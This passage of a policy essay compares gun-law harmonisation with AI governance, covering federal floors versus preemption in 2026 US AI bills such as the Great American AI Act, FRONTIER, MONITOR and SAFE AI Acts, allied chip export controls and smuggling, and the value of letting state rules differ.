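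The states did not agree as quickly as they had in 1996. Early in 2026 Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed the buyback, and Tasmania objected to paying half the cost of running it in Tasmania. Under a voluntary agreement, jurisdictions have to agree again each time somebody wants to raise the minimum.

#### What the island border adds

Australia has no land border, so foreign guns have to arrive by sea or air, where customs officers can inspect them. Most of its illegal guns seem to come from inside the country, where thieves stole them or owners never registered them or handed them in after 1996. The agreement narrowed the differences between states while the import ban and the sea limited supply from abroad.

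Canada's main gun laws are national, but it has a long land border with the United States, and Toronto police trace the large majority of the crime guns they seize to American sources. As in New Jersey, the high share doesn't mean that the laws fail, but it does suggest that a country can harmonise its own rules completely and still have a leakage problem with its neighbour. Every country is in this position with AI models and services, because a sea border doesn't keep them out.

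### Floors and ceilings in American AI bills

A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed, as in gun law, while a federal ceiling overrides stricter state rules, which lawyers call preemption. Most of the debate in Congress about state AI laws has been over how much preemption to allow.

Early proposals to limit state AI laws included almost no federal minimum rules to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Trump administration kept looking for other ways to limit state laws. According to CSIS, the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing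 and future state laws.

On June 4, 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards. The draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

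The draft did not preempt state laws on what happens "upon or after the deployment" of a model, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. A rule that companion chatbots must disclose that they are not human would probably have survived. A duty to test a model before release is harder to classify, because it concerns development but is meant to make deployment safer. Courts might have spent much of the three years deciding whether the law preempted such duties.

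Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned the current minimum into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

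The sponsors responded by narrowing the bill. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced on July 23, preempted state rules only on the catastrophic risks that the federal framework addressed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan reports that this left intact state powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing, and that the change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge.

By December, the main proposals no longer included even that limited ceiling. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which would override stronger state laws.

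| Proposal | Main federal requirement | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Safety frameworks for large developers | Barred for three years if they regulate model development |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Transparency, audits and incident reports | Preempted on catastrophic risk only |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Remain |
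| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government testing and binding safety standards | Remain |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three current proposals with formal support from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), its Democratic co-sponsor Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Republican Celeste Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Obernolte, who co-led the July bill, has not formally joined the revised version.

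#### When a ceiling would reduce protection

A ceiling ends leakage between states by removing the differences that cause it, but it may also remove the strict rule. Whether residents of the strict state lose depends on how much its rule was leaking. Suppose Congress replaced the rules of 10 and 0 in the example with a uniform rule of 3. With no border cost, the strict state would be slightly better off, because its rule of 10 was working like a rule of 2.1. With a border cost of 3, it would be much worse off, because its rule was working like a rule of 7.9.

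The state frontier laws look more like the second case, because much of what they require takes effect nationwide. Replacing them with something weaker would remove protection from Texans as well as New Yorkers. The June draft would have replaced them with similar federal duties, so the immediate loss might have been small. But it would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and it would have prevented states from tightening their frontier rules if the federal ones proved inadequate.

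Supporters of a ceiling are right that a floor doesn't end the patchwork. A developer could face a federal regulator and three state laws with different reporting deadlines. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte gave this as a reason for the uniform standard in the July bill. The added burden is modest while state laws resemble one another, and they have been converging without action by Congress. In December 2025, Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that New York's governor was proposing to replace the text of the state's bill with California's wording. A ceiling would be easier to justify if states began to make contradictory demands about how developers train models.

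The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, the strongest of the proposed minimum rules, would let the federal government block a dangerous model before its release, which state transparency laws can't do. Neither act could stop a developer in China from publishing a comparable model.

Timing is another weakness. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. None of the three proposals has passed, and the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

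### Matching export controls between countries

No government can impose minimum rules on other countries, so the United States has had to negotiate with allies over chip controls. It has had the most success with controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced equipment to China, but Chinese factories could still buy from Japan and from the Netherlands, where ASML, the leading maker of lithography machines, is based. Both countries agreed to similar controls in early 2023. Japan's took effect that July and the main Dutch ones that September.

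Buyers could use the months in between to get machines before the controls took effect, a gap in time rather than in territory. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, reaching 46 percent in the third quarter of that year. Part of the rise came from a backlog of older orders, many for less advanced machines that the controls didn't cover, so it overstates how much buyers rushed to beat the deadline.

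Export rules still differed after the allies acted. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on China reported that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than two years earlier. Most of these sales were lawful. The committee found that Japanese and Dutch companies could sell to some Chinese customers that American companies could not. As with gun laws, a seller under the stricter rule loses business while the buyer still gets the product elsewhere, unless the other seller's machine is a poor substitute.

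Countries' export controls are also less aligned on the newest AI chips than on some other technologies. Since 2024 the United States has waived some licence requirements for countries with equivalent controls on items such as quantum computers and certain chipmaking tools. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain were among the first to qualify. For finished AI chips, the United States relies mainly on its own law, which it applies to chips made abroad with American technology. This law works at the first sale because Nvidia is American, but enforcement after that often depends on a country that has no such rule.

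The largest gaps have been in countries that chips pass through. Singapore has said that it isn't obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies there to respect them. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the destination of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. A smuggler who told the supplier the truth would not have committed that offence. Malaysia moved closer to the American position in July 2025 by requiring a permit to export or tranship advanced American AI chips. That closes a legal gap, but how much smuggling it stops depends on inspections.

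The Wassenaar Arrangement, an older forum for agreeing on common export controls, has 42 members and works by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block changes. China is not a member. Smaller groups of allies can move faster, but they leave more countries outside. Even fully matching rules on shipping chips would not cover remote rental of chips in third countries unless the members also agreed on who may use them.

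### The case for letting rules differ

A uniform rule may reduce leakage but make it harder to find out whether the rule works. Nearly everything known about which gun rules reduce trafficking comes from comparing states with different rules. Weil and Knox could evaluate Virginia's handgun limit because Georgia and Florida did not have one, and Cook and Braga could study the Brady Act because 18 states already met its requirements. Australia changed its gun rules almost everywhere at once, and researchers still disagree about what the change achieved.

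CSIS makes a similar argument for AI, describing the states as test beds whose results should inform a federal law. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement. California added an outside evaluation requirement to its later bill in July 2025 and then removed it, while Illinois kept one. So far, the states' experiments mostly show what can pass a legislature. No one can compare developers' conduct before and after Illinois's audits until the audits begin in 2028, and the comparison will be difficult even then because the same few companies operate in every state.

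People in different places may also want different rules. A rancher in Wyoming has uses for a rifle that a resident of Newark does not, and Utah may want stricter protection for children using chatbots than its neighbours do. These differences are a good reason to let states decide matters whose effects stay mostly within their borders, but a weaker one when a model released under one state's lenient rule could help someone attack people in another. The July version of the FRONTIER Act separated local from shared risks in this way, but it set a ceiling on state rules for the shared risks, when a floor would have been enough to stop any state from falling below the standard.

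The most serious objection to uniformity is that the common rule may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. The three state frontier laws, for example, use a computing threshold that can miss capable distilled models. A state can correct its threshold in its next session, but if a federal ceiling used the same one, everyone would have to wait for Congress to change it.

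A floor carries less of this risk because states can add stricter rules, but they still can't loosen it. If a federal licensing system blocked useful models for no good reason, no state could opt out to show that a lighter approach was safe. An expiry date, like the three-year limit in the June draft, would force Congress to revisit either kind of rule. It works best if Congress also requires the regulator to collect the data needed to judge the rule before it expires.
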